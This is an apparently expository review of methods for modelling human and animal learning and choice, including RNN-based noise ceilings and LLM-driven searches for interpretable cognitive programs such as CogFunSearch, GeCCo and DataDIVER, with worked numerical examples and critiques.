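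The number of parameters in a model doesn't show how restrictive it is. In the game-playing data, a model with one parameter and a model with two were almost equally restrictive. Counting how many datasets a theory fits exactly can also mislead. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine two outcomes, $y_0$ and $y_1$, each between 0 and 1. One theory holds that $y_1$ is always larger. Another divides the square of possible pairs into a fine chessboard and permits only every other cell. Each theory permits exactly half of all pairs, but under the chessboard theory every pair is very close to a permitted one. The chessboard theory's restrictiveness is therefore only 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the other theory.

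Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that both measures score a theory at its best-fitting parameter values, whereas a working theory also includes beliefs about which values are plausible. Einsiedler instead drew parameters from a distribution based on a meta-analysis of earlier studies, without fitting anything to the test data. On lottery data from the same experiment, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility theory 85%, and disappointment aversion 3%. About a third of prospect theory's completeness therefore came from fitting it to these particular people.

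The same concern applies to programs with parameters fitted to each subject, but restrictiveness is hard to measure for learning tasks. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure it by drawing a random answer for each of 25 lotteries, but a bandit task has no comparable list of questions. A researcher would have to draw random learning rules instead, and the result would depend on how they were drawn.

### A neural network as a stand-in for the ceiling

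When researchers use a large RNN's held-out score as the ceiling, their estimate is on average too low or exactly right, because the RNN's expected NLL is the entropy plus its own divergence. A better network, more data or more careful tuning can raise the estimate, but the score doesn't show how much improvement is still possible. On one rat dataset discussed later, an RNN predicted worse than a handcrafted model, so it can't have been at the ceiling there.

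If the estimated ceiling is too low, the program looks closer to the real ceiling than it is. Suppose again that the true probability is 0.8 and the program gives 0.7, and that an RNN gives 0.72. In expected log-likelihood, the program covers 95% of the distance from chance to the RNN, but only 87% of the distance from chance to the real ceiling. The program scores close to the RNN because both underestimate the true probability by similar amounts.

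On a small test set, an RNN can also score above the ceiling by luck. Over 150 choices with a true probability of 0.8, the perfect model's average NLL has a mean of 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.045, which is larger than the expected gap of 0.026 between it and the 0.7 model. Comparing two models on the same choices helps because most of the luck is shared, but the difference between them still has a standard deviation of about 0.018.

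If larger networks don't predict better than a smaller one, the smaller one may be near the ceiling. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* tested eight language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in experiments the models had trained on, their NLLs were between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 new experiments, their NLLs ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. The paper concludes that the models can estimate a noise ceiling for the kinds of experiment in their training data, but that nobody has validated such estimates for other kinds. Even for the familiar experiments, the evidence is indirect, because all eight models had the same training data and objective and could all be missing the same patterns in behaviour.

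### Separating noise from a wrong theory

*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* (Ger, Shahar and Shahar, 2024) uses RNNs to find out why a theory predicts some people worse than others. Either those people choose more randomly, or they follow a strategy that the theory lacks. If an RNN predicts a person much better than the theory does, the theory is probably wrong for that person, but if the RNN does no better, the person probably chooses more randomly.

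The test used 300 simulated agents doing the two-stage task, 100 for each of three strategies: a mix of model-free and model-based learning, a habit strategy, and one called K-dominant hand. For every strategy, the RNN predicted new choices better than any model except the one that had generated them. Its predictions came close to the ceiling but stayed below it, as they must mathematically.

Ger and colleagues then imagined three laboratories that each knew only one of the strategies. Each laboratory had to decide whether each agent followed its own model or an unknown one, by checking whether its model or the RNN predicted the agent better. They were right 86% of the time with the RNN and 70% with a logistic regression in its place, which is only slightly better than the two-thirds they would have got right by answering "unknown" for every agent.

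They also proposed measuring noise without test data, by counting the passes through the data before a network's score on validation data peaks, which is when researchers stop training. The peak comes earlier for noisy choices, which contain less to learn. In the simulations, this count correlated with an agent's true noise at −0.62 to −0.74. It also depends on the network's size and the amount of data, so it can only rank people who did the same task for the same number of trials.

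Ger and colleagues applied both methods to 54 people who had done the two-stage task in three sessions. The standard theory, a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, predicted people with lower IQ scores somewhat worse (a correlation of 0.28). The RNN predicted better than the theory on average, but its advantage was unrelated to IQ (a correlation of 0.07). The RNN's training also reached its best point sooner for people with lower scores. Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that these people chose more randomly, and that the theory was no more wrong for them than for anyone else.

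This conclusion holds only if the RNN is equally close to the ceiling for everyone. If people with lower scores used strategies that were harder for the network to learn, they would look noisy too. The sessions were also months apart, so a person who changed strategy between them would have looked unpredictable. Ger and colleagues warn against assuming that an RNN performs as well as the true model on real data.

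### Networks that adapt to each person

An RNN can also beat a handcrafted model, even one whose equations are correct, by using a person's earlier choices to infer how that person tends to choose. In the earlier group, half choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, so the best prediction before the first choice is 0.5. If the person then chooses A, the chance that they belong to the first half rises to 0.9, and the best prediction for the next choice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second A it is 0.89. A network with a memory can learn to make this inference from the data, even though its weights are the same for everybody. A handcrafted model with one set of parameters for the whole group usually can't.

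Dezfouli and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019. Katahira (2025) calls the effect individual difference tracking. In *Excessive Flexibility?*, he worked out its consequences with simulated subjects, whose true strategy is known. Each of the 100 subjects did two sessions of 200 trials, choosing between two options whose reward probabilities swapped every 50 trials. He trained the models on one session and tested them on the other.

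The subjects followed a version of Q-learning with forgetting. They updated the chosen option's value as usual, and the other option's value decayed towards zero at the same rate $\alpha$:

$$Q_{\text{other}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{other}}$$

When all subjects had a learning rate of 0.5, both the RNN and the correct model with common parameters recovered the true choice probabilities almost exactly. Katahira then gave half of the subjects a learning rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The correct model with common parameters fitted a rate in between, too fast for one half and too slow for the other, and diverged from the true probabilities by about 0.05 per trial. The RNN's predictions were off for about the first 20 trials and then followed each subject closely, and its overall divergence was below 0.01.

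A researcher who saw the correct model predict significantly worse than the RNN might look for a missing mechanism that doesn't exist. When Katahira fitted the correct model to each subject separately, it did at least as well as the RNN. Smaller differences between subjects can also give the RNN an advantage. It began to benefit when the two learning rates were about 0.4 apart, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and it could also adapt to differences in the inverse temperature.

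This suggests always fitting the handcrafted model individually, but another simulation shows how that can fail. Its subjects learned at different rates from positive and negative prediction errors. Their parameters varied continuously, with learning rates of 0.4 to 0.9 for positive errors and 0.1 to 0.6 for negative ones, and inverse temperatures of 1 to 4. These individual differences were harder for the RNN to pick up. It predicted better than the correct model with common parameters, but worse than the correct model fitted individually.

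When Katahira fitted ordinary Q-learning to each individual separately, its accuracy did not differ significantly from the RNN's ($t(99) = 1.61$, $p = 0.11$), even though Q-learning has a single learning rate and is therefore the wrong model. Q-learning lost accuracy because it lacked the second learning rate, and the RNN lost about as much because it adapted imperfectly. A researcher who treated the RNN's accuracy as the ceiling would have accepted Q-learning and never tried the correct model.

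Katahira draws different conclusions depending on how the researcher fitted the handcrafted model:

| Handcrafted model | Against an RNN trained on everyone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted individually | Predicts worse | It probably lacks something |
| Fitted individually | Ties | Little, because the RNN may adapt poorly to individuals |
| Common parameters | Predicts worse | Little, because the RNN may lead only by adapting |
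| Common parameters | Ties | A much better model is unlikely, if the RNN learned the true process |

The top row also has an exception. When Katahira gave every subject the same parameters, the correct model tied with the RNN if it was fitted to all subjects in common, but predicted worse if it was fitted individually, because each subject's parameters had to be estimated from only 200 trials. An individually fitted model can therefore predict worse than an RNN even when it is correct, so it's worth fitting both ways before concluding that the model is missing something.

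Kasenberg and colleagues fitted their programs to each participant individually but their RNN to pooled data, so a tie in their human comparison is also weak evidence.

### Checking for adaptation

Katahira proposes a way to test whether an RNN adapts to individuals. The researcher first feeds the trained network 50 trials from simulated subjects with a wide range of parameters, so that its internal state starts from many different positions. The network then generates choices sampled from its own predictions, and the researcher fits a handcrafted model to them. If the estimated parameters spread out, the network has kept information about the individual, but if they cluster around one value regardless of the initial trials, it has not adapted.

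The fully trained RNN produced estimates around both values for the simulated subjects with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.9. After 200 training steps, the estimates clustered around 0.5, and the network's predictions matched those of the correct model with parameters shared by all subjects. The network first learned what the subjects had in common and later learned how they differed.

Katahira found no reliable way to stop training between these two stages. In the simulation where every subject had learning rates of 0.8 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, a network stopped after 100 steps behaved as if both rates were between 0.3 and 0.4, so it had missed the shared strategy as well. Reducing the network's size didn't help either, because two units were enough to adapt to individuals. Purely linear networks adapted less, but they couldn't reproduce ordinary Q-learning. The check takes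 several hours per network on a laptop, and it works only if the network's representation of a person stays stable while the network plays.

Katahira tried the approach on three real datasets. In one, an online experiment with 143 people, each pair of options came up for only 24 trials, and the check showed little adaptation by the RNN. Ordinary Q-learning and the version with two learning rates predicted worse than the RNN whether they were fitted individually or with common parameters, so they almost certainly lacked something. Models that added forgetting or a tendency to repeat choices matched or beat the RNN when fitted individually, but not with common parameters. Because the RNN seemed to adapt very little, Katahira suspects that even these models leave something out.

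A laboratory experiment with 20 people used the same design. Three of the models with common parameters predicted about as well as the RNN, which suggests that they were adequate, though with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In the third dataset, 40 people did two sessions of 160 trials about a week apart. Most of the models predicted about as well as the RNN when fitted individually, but worse with common parameters. The check showed a slight spread, so the RNN's advantage might come from adapting to individuals, and Katahira could not tell whether the best handcrafted model was missing anything.

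He doubts that general rules are possible, because the effect depends on the task, the length of the sessions and how much people differ. Several short sessions per person make adaptation harder and let researchers fit and test a handcrafted model on the same people. For longer sessions, he recommends building individual differences into the network explicitly, for example by giving it a summary of each person. Even then, the network may pick up the differences through its memory and not use the summary.

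The distinction between adapting to a person and modelling how that person learns is also less clear than the simulations suggest. A network will respond to a change in someone's learning rate during a session much as it would to a change of person. Handcrafted models can adapt to individuals too. If some people prefer the left key, a model with a bonus for repeating the last choice will predict their choices better, even if they have no habit of repeating.

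## How are short programs found from data, and how is shortness measured?

Training a neural network shifts its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the NLL. Code can't be adjusted gradually in this way, so researchers who wanted a readable model wrote the code themselves and used a computer only to fit the parameters. Newer methods have a language model write candidate programs and use the data to choose which to keep.

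*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced this method in mathematics, under the name FunSearch, for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Modelling choice behaviour is one such problem. Thinking of a good learning rule can take years, but a computer can quickly fit a given rule to a rat's choices and score it.

### Two nested loops

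Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to reward learning in three species and called the result CogFunSearch. An outer loop changes the code and an inner loop changes the parameters. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, reused the procedure for rock-paper-scissors and describe a round roughly as follows:

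1. The search picks a parent program from those it has already scored, favouring high scores, along with a few other programs for comparison.
2. A language model receives background on the task, these programs and their scores, and an instruction to edit the parent so that it scores higher.
3. Gradient descent fits the new program's parameters to part of the data.
4. The search scores the program on the rest of the data and adds it to the pool of possible parents.

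For reward learning, the inner loop fits each subject separately, on half of the sessions at a time. The program's score is its normalized likelihood on the other half, averaged over subjects.

Testing on held-out sessions penalises superfluous parameters but not superfluous lines of code, so this score does little to keep programs short.

The inner loop can also fail, because gradient descent may stop at a poor setting of the parameters. The search therefore runs it from several random starting points. Kasenberg and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts per fit during the search and up to 1,000 for the final scores. Even so, a good program whose parameters are hard to fit can score badly in the outer loop and leave few descendants.

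The search starts from a template that fixes a program's inputs and outputs. The template that Wang and colleagues print ignores its inputs and returns the same number for rock, paper and scissors, so each move has a probability of one third. The language model adds everything else through its edits.

The prompt also affects how good the discovered programs are. In *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) applied an early version of CogFunSearch to data from rats that chose between two options with drifting rewards. The search found better programs when the prompt described the dataset and suggested reinforcement learning as a framework than when the prompt was uninformative. Its programs beat the best handcrafted model of these rats, whether the search started from scratch or from programs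 the researchers supplied, but they fell short of a neural network.

The hint makes the search more efficient but probably also biases it, because a language model given a suggestion to use reinforcement learning will tend to write variants of Q-learning. To show that the data favour reinforcement learning, researchers would need a second search with an equally detailed prompt based on a rival theory.

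### A smaller search with feedback

GeCCo, the system described in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025), prompts a language model ten times in a row for three models of behaviour each time, without keeping a pool of programs. A run therefore produces 30 candidates. Rmus and colleagues did five runs per task and needed at most eight hours per task on four graphics processors.

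The prompt contains a plain-language description of the task, the trial-by-trial choices of some participants, rules for the format of the answer and a sample function. The language model replies with three Python functions. The system fits each one to a second group of participants, from 20 starting points, and computes its BIC. After the first round, the prompt also shows the best function so far and lists the parameter names already tried, so the language model doesn't repeat itself. After the last round, the researchers compare the best function with a published model on a third group of participants.

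This feedback contains the winning code but not the choices that the winning model predicted badly, which the automated version of regret minimisation does supply. Rmus and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and estimated how much each part lowered the BIC of the resulting models. The feedback still lowered it most, by 17.0 points, followed by the participants' data (12.8), the task description (9.8) and the sample function (9.4). Each estimate has a standard error of 2.3, so the order of the last three is uncertain.

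One program found by the search predicts people's choices between two options described by four features. Each feature had a stated validity, which measures how well it predicts the better option. The program multiplies each validity by a power of a discount $d$, so the four weights are $v_1$, $v_2 d$, $v_3 d^2$ and $v_4 d^3$.

Suppose the validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With $d = 1$, the person weighs every feature by its validity. With $d = 0.3$, the weights are 0.90, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.02. Each feature outweighs all the later ones together, so the person in effect decides by the best feature that differs between the options. With $d = 1.14$, the weights all lie between 0.89 and 0.91, so the person in effect counts features. Psychologists had treated these as three separate strategies. The best published model could also imitate all three, but needed a separate fitted weight for each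 feature.

Rmus and colleagues also tested the search on simulated choices. For a Q-learner with different learning rates for good and bad surprises, GeCCo recovered the true model. For a Q-learner that tended to repeat its last choice, it instead produced a model in which values decay. The two are easy to confuse because, when values are positive, decay in the value of an unchosen option also favours the option chosen last.

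Another check found no signs that the language model had memorised the prompts. It doesn't rule out that the language model had learned the published models for these tasks, because they are classics and its training text very likely included discussion of them.

### Counting symbols

GeCCo uses BIC to keep its models short, but BIC penalizes only the number of parameters, not the length of the rest of the code. Wang and colleagues did not use BIC because all their programs had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of choices, so BIC would have ranked them by fit alone. They instead used Halstead effort, a software engineering measure that estimates how much work it takes to understand and write a program.

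Halstead's measures start from four counts. Operators are symbols that do something, such as =, + and *, and operands are the variables and constants they act on. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the numbers of different operators and operands, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the numbers of times they appear in total. Volume $V$, difficulty $D$ and effort $E$ are then

$$V = (N_1+N_2)\,\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2), \qquad D = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}, \qquad E = D \times V$$

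The Q-learning update `q = q + a*(r - q)` has five operators (=, +, *, − and the pair of brackets), each used once, so $\eta_1 = N_1 = 5$. It has three operands (q, a and r), and q appears three times, so $\eta_2 = 3$ and $N_2 = 5$. The volume is $10 \times \log_2 8 = 30$, the difficulty is $2.5 \times 5/3 = 4.17$, and the effort is 125.

Volume is the number of bits needed to write the line down. The line contains ten symbols, and telling eight different symbols apart takes three bits each, so its volume is 30 bits. Difficulty rises with the variety of operators and with how often the code reuses each operand. Effort also depends on the counting rules. If the brackets don't count, the effort of the same line falls to 84, so only efforts computed by the same tool are comparable.

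| Code | Volume | Difficulty | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| `q = q + a*(r - q)` | 30 | 4.17 | 125 |
| `delta = r - q` then `q = q + a*delta` | 36 | 3.50 | 126 |
| `q = (1 - a)*q + a*r` | 38 | 3.75 | 143 |
| `q = a + q*(r - q)` | 30 | 4.17 | 125 |

The programs in the first three rows compute the same thing, but their efforts differ by up to 14%. The last row has a different rule, in which the value serves as its own learning rate. Psychologists would not recognise this rule, but it has the same effort as the Q-learning update because the counts are the same.

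Halstead effort and BIC can also rank the simplicity of two models differently. Suppose a program has a second line, `c = c + k*(1 - c)`, that tracks how often the person has recently pressed a key. The two lines together have an effort of 288. If the second line reuses the learning rate `a` instead of `k`, the effort rises to 332, because the code repeats an operand more often. Sharing the rate removes a parameter, so BIC favours the shared version unless a separate rate improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra parameter.

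Description length, an idea from information theory, is the total number of bits needed to write down a model's code, its fitted parameters, and the choices in the data, encoded using the model's probabilities. The bits for the choices equal the NLL divided by $\ln 2$. Halstead volume can serve as a rough measure of the code's length. Each parameter usually takes $\tfrac12 \log_2 T$ bits, or about 5 bits for $T = 1{,}000$ trials, which is the BIC penalty in other units.

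With a shared learning rate, the second line raises the volume from 30 to 66 bits, so it shortens the total description only if it lowers the NLL by more than about 25 nats. Over 1,000 choices, that is 0.025 nats per choice, a substantial gain. Over the 617,871 choices that Eckstein and colleagues collected, it is only 0.00004, so almost any line that improves the fit at all would be kept. Description length therefore limits the length of programs less as datasets grow.

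### Fit first, then simplify

DataDIVER, the system of Kasenberg and colleagues, measures fit and simplicity separately and never combines them into a single score. It uses AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, and works in two stages followed by a rewrite.

The first stage maximises fit and ignores length. The researchers ran it three times on each dataset, from different random seeds, with 100,000 steps per run. The prompts vary at random. Some ask the language model to combine the strengths of the programs it is given, and others ask it to add an idea from the literature that those programs lack. The best programs from this stage are the ones that tie with neural networks, but on average they have 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the handcrafted model, 2.7 times as many lines and 3.2 times as many memory variables. One has 20 memory variables and several overlapping versions of the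 same prediction-error update.

The first stage also leaves behind a huge number of less accurate programs, many of them simpler. DataDIVER keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning the programs for which no other program is better on one criterion without being worse on the other. Suppose the search has found four:

| Program | Score | Halstead effort | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.660 | 40,000 | Yes |
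| B | 0.657 | 9,000 | Yes |
| C | 0.650 | 12,000 | No, because B is better on both |
| D | 0.620 | 3,000 | Yes |

The second stage starts from the frontier. The prompt now asks the language model to simplify, and the search favours programs with low volume and difficulty. It discards any program whose score falls below a floor, which the researchers set at a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the gain over the handcrafted model:

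$$\text{floor} = s_B + \alpha\,(s^* - s_B)$$

Here $s_B$ is the handcrafted model's score and $s^*$ is the best score from any first-stage run. The researchers ran the stage separately with $\alpha$ at 50%, 75% and 90%, and kept the program with the lowest effort from each run. If the handcrafted model scores 0.600 and the best program is A, the floors are 0.630, 0.645 and 0.654. Program B meets all three floors and D meets none, although both lie on the frontier.

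The first stage ignores simplicity so that the search can reach accurate but complicated programs before it is pushed to shorten them. Wang and colleagues instead had AlphaEvolve optimise fit and Halstead effort together from the beginning, then took the simplest frontier program that scored within 0.005 of the best one. In the example, this rule would pick B. On one of the rat datasets, though, DataDIVER's best programs led the handcrafted model by only about 0.005, so the same margin would have allowed programs that did no better than that model. DataDIVER's floors allow a smaller drop from the best score when the lead is smaller, but they also depend on the handcrafted model. Against a better handcrafted model that scored 0.640, the 50% floor would rise from 0.630 to 0.650.

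The second stage removed most of the code's complexity. Programs required to keep at least 90% of the gain had 30% of the effort of the best-fitting programs. The figure fell to 14% at a 75% floor and 10% at a 50% floor. Programs at the 50% floor were simpler than the handcrafted models, with 59% of the effort on average.

Halstead effort does not measure documentation, organisation or consistent style, so a stronger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote each program to make it readable. To check that the rewrite computes the same function, DataDIVER runs both versions on 100 random sequences of ten trials, with random parameters, and compares their outputs and memory contents. With up to ten attempts per program, the rewrite succeeded for 41 of 43 programs, and the researchers kept the other two unchanged.

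This check is strict in that it also compares memory contents, so a rewrite can't drop even a redundant variable. But it covers only short, random histories. A program might change its behaviour only after someone pressed the same one of four keys ten times in a row, and the chance that any of the 100 test sequences would contain such a run is about 1 in 2,600. Real blocks on the four-key task last 150 trials, and people do press the same key repeatedly.

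Finally, DataDIVER tests which parts of a program contribute to its score. It deletes single lines, replaces the right-hand side of an assignment with zeros or ones, or reduces an expression such as x + y to x, and measures how much the score drops after each change. The researchers used these results to assemble one "synthesis" program per dataset by hand. They started from a discovered program, removed the parts that contributed nothing and added useful parts from the other programs. They did not add ideas from the literature themselves.

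### Searching for equations without a language model

An older approach looks for equations by regression. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, used SINDy, an algorithm that physicists and engineers apply to moving systems. Participants played inspectors at a phone factory. On each of 100 trials, they saw whether a phone worked and then stated the probability that the next one would, so the researchers did not have to infer the expectation $Q$ from choices.

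SINDy assumes that the next value of $Q$ is a weighted sum of terms from a list that the researcher supplies. This list had 26 terms, including $Q$, the outcome $r$ (1 for a working phone), the trial number $t$, their squares and products, and several terms that fade over time. The algorithm first fits all the weights at once. It then removes one term at a time, always the one whose removal harms the fit least, until a single term is left. Finally, it puts terms back for as long as each reduces the remaining error by at least 5%.

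In the first study, with 455 people, two terms survived:

$$\Delta Q = 0.11\,r - 0.24\,Q^2$$

LaFollette and colleagues print the left side of the equation as the next value of $Q$, but the stable point they derive follows only if the left side is the change in $Q$. A second study with 177 people gave the same two terms, with weights of 0.10 and 0.17. SINDy could have found the ordinary Q-learning update, but that update fitted worse.

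According to the equation, expectations stop rising at $\sqrt{0.11/0.24}$, or 0.68, even if every phone works. A person who expects 0.80 and sees a working phone should lower their expectation by 0.04, whereas Q-learning never predicts a drop in that case. People who expected more than 0.68 did lower their estimates after seeing a working phone. Noise in the answers could produce part of this, since an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one whatever the person has learned.

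The list of terms limits what the method can find. It contained $Q$ and $Q^2$ but no power in between. When LaFollette and colleagues let the exponent vary, it averaged 1.52 in the first study and 1.43 in the second, and the fit improved for 61% and 78% of participants. So the exponent of exactly 2 comes partly from the choice of terms on the list. The researchers also chose the 5% threshold, and a different one could have kept more or fewer terms.

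SINDy can only model variables that researchers can observe, and in a bandit task they cannot observe the values a person assigns to the options. LaFollette and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing Q-learning with their equation in published models of choice, which improved the BIC on eight of nine datasets. SPICE, from *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, instead derives its equations from the internal variables of a trained RNN, which researchers can record. Its equations can have different terms for different people, whereas in most models only the parameter values differ. The equations for people with depression lacked a nonlinear term linked to exploration.

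Equations extracted from an RNN can be no better than the RNN itself. If it underestimates the effect of rewards, as the networks in Xie's simulations did, the equations will too.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) compares the two approaches and suggests combining them. A language model can write almost any program but inherits the biases of its training data, while equation search follows the data but can express much less.

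### Does low effort mean a readable program?

Kasenberg and colleagues offer some evidence that programs with higher Halstead effort are harder to understand. They found their programs at the 50% floor easy to understand, those at the 75% floor fully understandable with moderate work, and those at the 90% floor often impossible to understand completely. This matches the order of the effort scores. But they were specialists who had built the system, and they read the programs after the rewrite, which improved things the effort score doesn't measure.

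The effort score also does not account for how much data a variable holds. The best simple program that Wang and colleagues found for human rock-paper-scissors players stores a table of 27 values. A line of code that makes all 27 fade gets the same score as one that makes three fade, but a reader following the program on paper has nine times as much to write. The score can also overstate the effort of reading familiar code. Psychologists, for example, already know the Q-learning update and can read it almost effortlessly. A direct test would give readers programs with equal effort scores but different names and layouts, ask them to predict the next choice, and compare their speed and errors.

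Names are the most worrying omission, because a language model chooses them. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Automated discovery of interpretable cognitive programs underlying reward-guided behavior* that some of the programs CogFunSearch found were hard to parse. A program that is easy to read but has wrong names may do more harm, and the code that Rmus and colleagues print contains several such names.

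In the program for choosing between options with four features, a parameter called `temperature` multiplies the difference in value, so a higher temperature makes choices less random, the opposite of the usual convention. The programs for a two-armed bandit and a working-memory task both have a parameter called `forgetting`, but a higher value means less forgetting in the first and more in the second. In the bandit program, the parameter multiplies the value of the unchosen option, so a setting of 0.9 keeps 90% of the value. In the working-memory program, it sets the fraction of the way that each memory moves back to its starting point, so 0.9 loses 90%.

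A third case is harder to spot. In the program for the two-stage task, `common_lr` sets how fast a person learns from common transitions between states, as its name suggests, but it also sets how fast they learn about rewards after both common and rare transitions. If patients differed from healthy people on this parameter, its name would suggest a difference in their knowledge of the transitions, when the difference might lie entirely in how they learn from rewards.

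DataDIVER's check on its rewrites can't catch such errors because it compares only numbers, not names. Its programs use terms from the literature such as "learning rate" and "perseveration". When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs for the four-key task, they thought the update to the pressed key's value was ordinary error-driven learning. The automatic deletions then showed that this update could be simplified to overwriting the old value with the latest reward, which looks more like working memory than gradual learning.

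Having a language model interpret the programs can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues had a language model list the main ideas in each program on the frontier, then searched these lists for key phrases, and found Q-learning in nearly all of the programs. A language model can take a phrase like that from a variable name or a comment as easily as from the computation. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds to the search some of the evaluation steps that human modellers usually carry out. A simpler precaution would be to replace every name with a neutral letter and delete the comments before a person or a model interprets the program.

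## Do the programs match neural networks on held-out people and animals?

In the first CogFunSearch report, from early 2025, a simple neural network predicted rats' choices significantly better than the programs did. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues concluded that the programs still had substantial room for improvement.

That summer, Castro and colleagues reported that their programs beat the best handcrafted model for each of three species. The neural networks apparently still predicted better than the programs. Kasenberg and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on CogFunSearch, wrote in 2026 that earlier language-model searches had not matched deep networks at predicting learning. They believe their own programs were the first purely symbolic models to match them.

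### Four tasks with published models

Rmus and colleagues tested GeCCo, the smaller search, on one task from each of four areas. In the first, people judge which of two products is better from four expert ratings. The second is a two-armed bandit where people also see the reward they would have got from the other option, and the third is the two-stage task. In the fourth, a test of working memory, people learn by trial and error which key goes with each of three or six stimuli. The table compares GeCCo's best program with the best published model by BIC, and with Centaur by NLL. Lower is better for both.

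| Task | GeCCo, BIC | Published model, BIC | GeCCo, NLL | Centaur, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 39.4 | 52.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Two-armed bandit | 78.0 | 85.2 | 26.2 | 53.6 |
| Two-stage task | 432.5 | 437.4 | 214.1 | 206.0 |
| Working memory | 267.3 | 275.2 | 120.7 | 127.4 |

GeCCo has the lower BIC in every row. On the two-stage task, with 16 test participants, the difference was not significant (p = 0.27).

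A model can have a lower BIC because it predicts better or because it has fewer parameters. On the product task, GeCCo's advantage seems to come entirely from having fewer parameters. Each person made 96 choices, so BIC adds 4.6 points per parameter. The published model has four weights and a temperature, while GeCCo's program has a discount and a temperature. The three extra parameters add 13.7 points, more than GeCCo's whole lead of 12.6. That puts the published model's NLL at about 14.6, slightly better than GeCCo's 15.1. GeCCo's program is simpler and predicts about equally well. On the bandit, GeCCo's program has five parameters and the published model has six, which accounts for about 5 points of GeCCo's 7.3-point lead.

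Rmus and colleagues used Centaur's performance as a stand-in for the ceiling on explainable variance. Because their programs matched or beat it, they concluded that the programs capture most of that variance. But the comparison was uneven, because they fitted each program's parameters to a person's choices and computed its NLL on those same choices, whereas Centaur has one set of weights for everybody. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which introduced Centaur, tested handcrafted models more strictly, fitting one joint set of parameters to the training participants and scoring the models on new people.

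AIC gives a rough correction, based on the assumption that fitting $k$ parameters makes the NLL about $k$ points lower than it would be on new choices. Adding 2 points on the product task puts GeCCo at 17.1, behind Centaur's 15.4. On the two-stage task, where GeCCo was already behind, the gap grows to about 11 points. GeCCo stays ahead on the other two tasks. On the bandit task, Centaur's NLL is twice that of a five-parameter program, so Centaur must be far from the ceiling there.

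*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, a later study, shows that scores on fitted choices can be very misleading. It introduces DisCo, a search similar to CogFunSearch, and compares it with GeCCo on three tasks. In one task, people say whether they have seen a word before. GeCCo's programs adjusted their threshold for saying yes according to the person's earlier answers. When the researchers fitted and scored all the models on each person's whole sequence of about 100 answers, GeCCo's programs had the best (lowest) BIC, at 76.9, compared with 83.5 for the standard model and 89.9 for DisCo's programs.

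In their main comparison, the researchers instead fitted the parameters on the first 50 answers and computed the BIC on the last 50. DisCo's programs scored 56.0, the standard model 61.8 and GeCCo's programs 837.9. Guessing would have scored 69. GeCCo's flexible threshold had fitted the first half so closely that its predictions for the second half were confidently wrong. This test favoured DisCo, which uses the same split during its search. Both systems also ran on a smaller language model than the ones Rmus and colleagues had used. On the other two tasks, the systems scored about equally on whole sequences, and DisCo scored better on split ones.

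### Five datasets, one average

Kasenberg and colleagues compared their programs with RNNs on choices that neither had been fitted to, using the four-key task of Eckstein and colleagues and four animal datasets. In one animal dataset, rats poke their noses into one of two ports whose reward probabilities drift. In another, rats do a version of the two-stage task. Fruit flies choose between two odours in a Y-shaped maze, and monkeys choose among three images, one of which the experimenters sometimes replace with a new one.

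The table gives differences in normalized likelihood, in percentage points, for the programs from DataDIVER's first stage, which optimises fit and ignores length. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Dataset | Programs minus handcrafted model | Programs minus RNN | RNN minus handcrafted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, four keys | +5.8 | −0.9 | +6.7 |
| Rats, two-stage task | +1.4 | +0.17 | +1.2 |
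| Flies | +0.51 | +0.14 | +0.37 |
| Rats, two ports | +0.50 | no significant difference | not reported |
| Monkeys | +0.47 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The programs beat the handcrafted model on every dataset. They beat the RNN on flies, monkeys and rats doing the two-stage task, but lost to it on humans. Averaged over the five datasets, the programs and RNNs differed by 0.05 points (p = 0.88).

That average is so small mainly because a win of 1.0 on monkeys cancels a loss of 0.9 on humans. The p-value comes from only five widely spread numbers, so the true average could be most of a point above or below zero. The test therefore could not have detected a small but consistent advantage for either side.

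The human result matters most because it is the only dataset on which the RNN was far ahead of the handcrafted model. The programs gained 5.8 of the 6.7 points between the two models, or about 87%. Kasenberg and colleagues do not report this percentage, which is calculated from their figures. It would be about 98% if measured from chance instead of from the handcrafted model.

The remaining 0.9 points are a small difference per choice, but they add up over a block of trials. At a normalized likelihood near 0.68, they amount to about 0.013 nats per choice, or 2 nats over 150 trials. The RNN therefore assigns a typical block of choices about seven times the probability that the program does.

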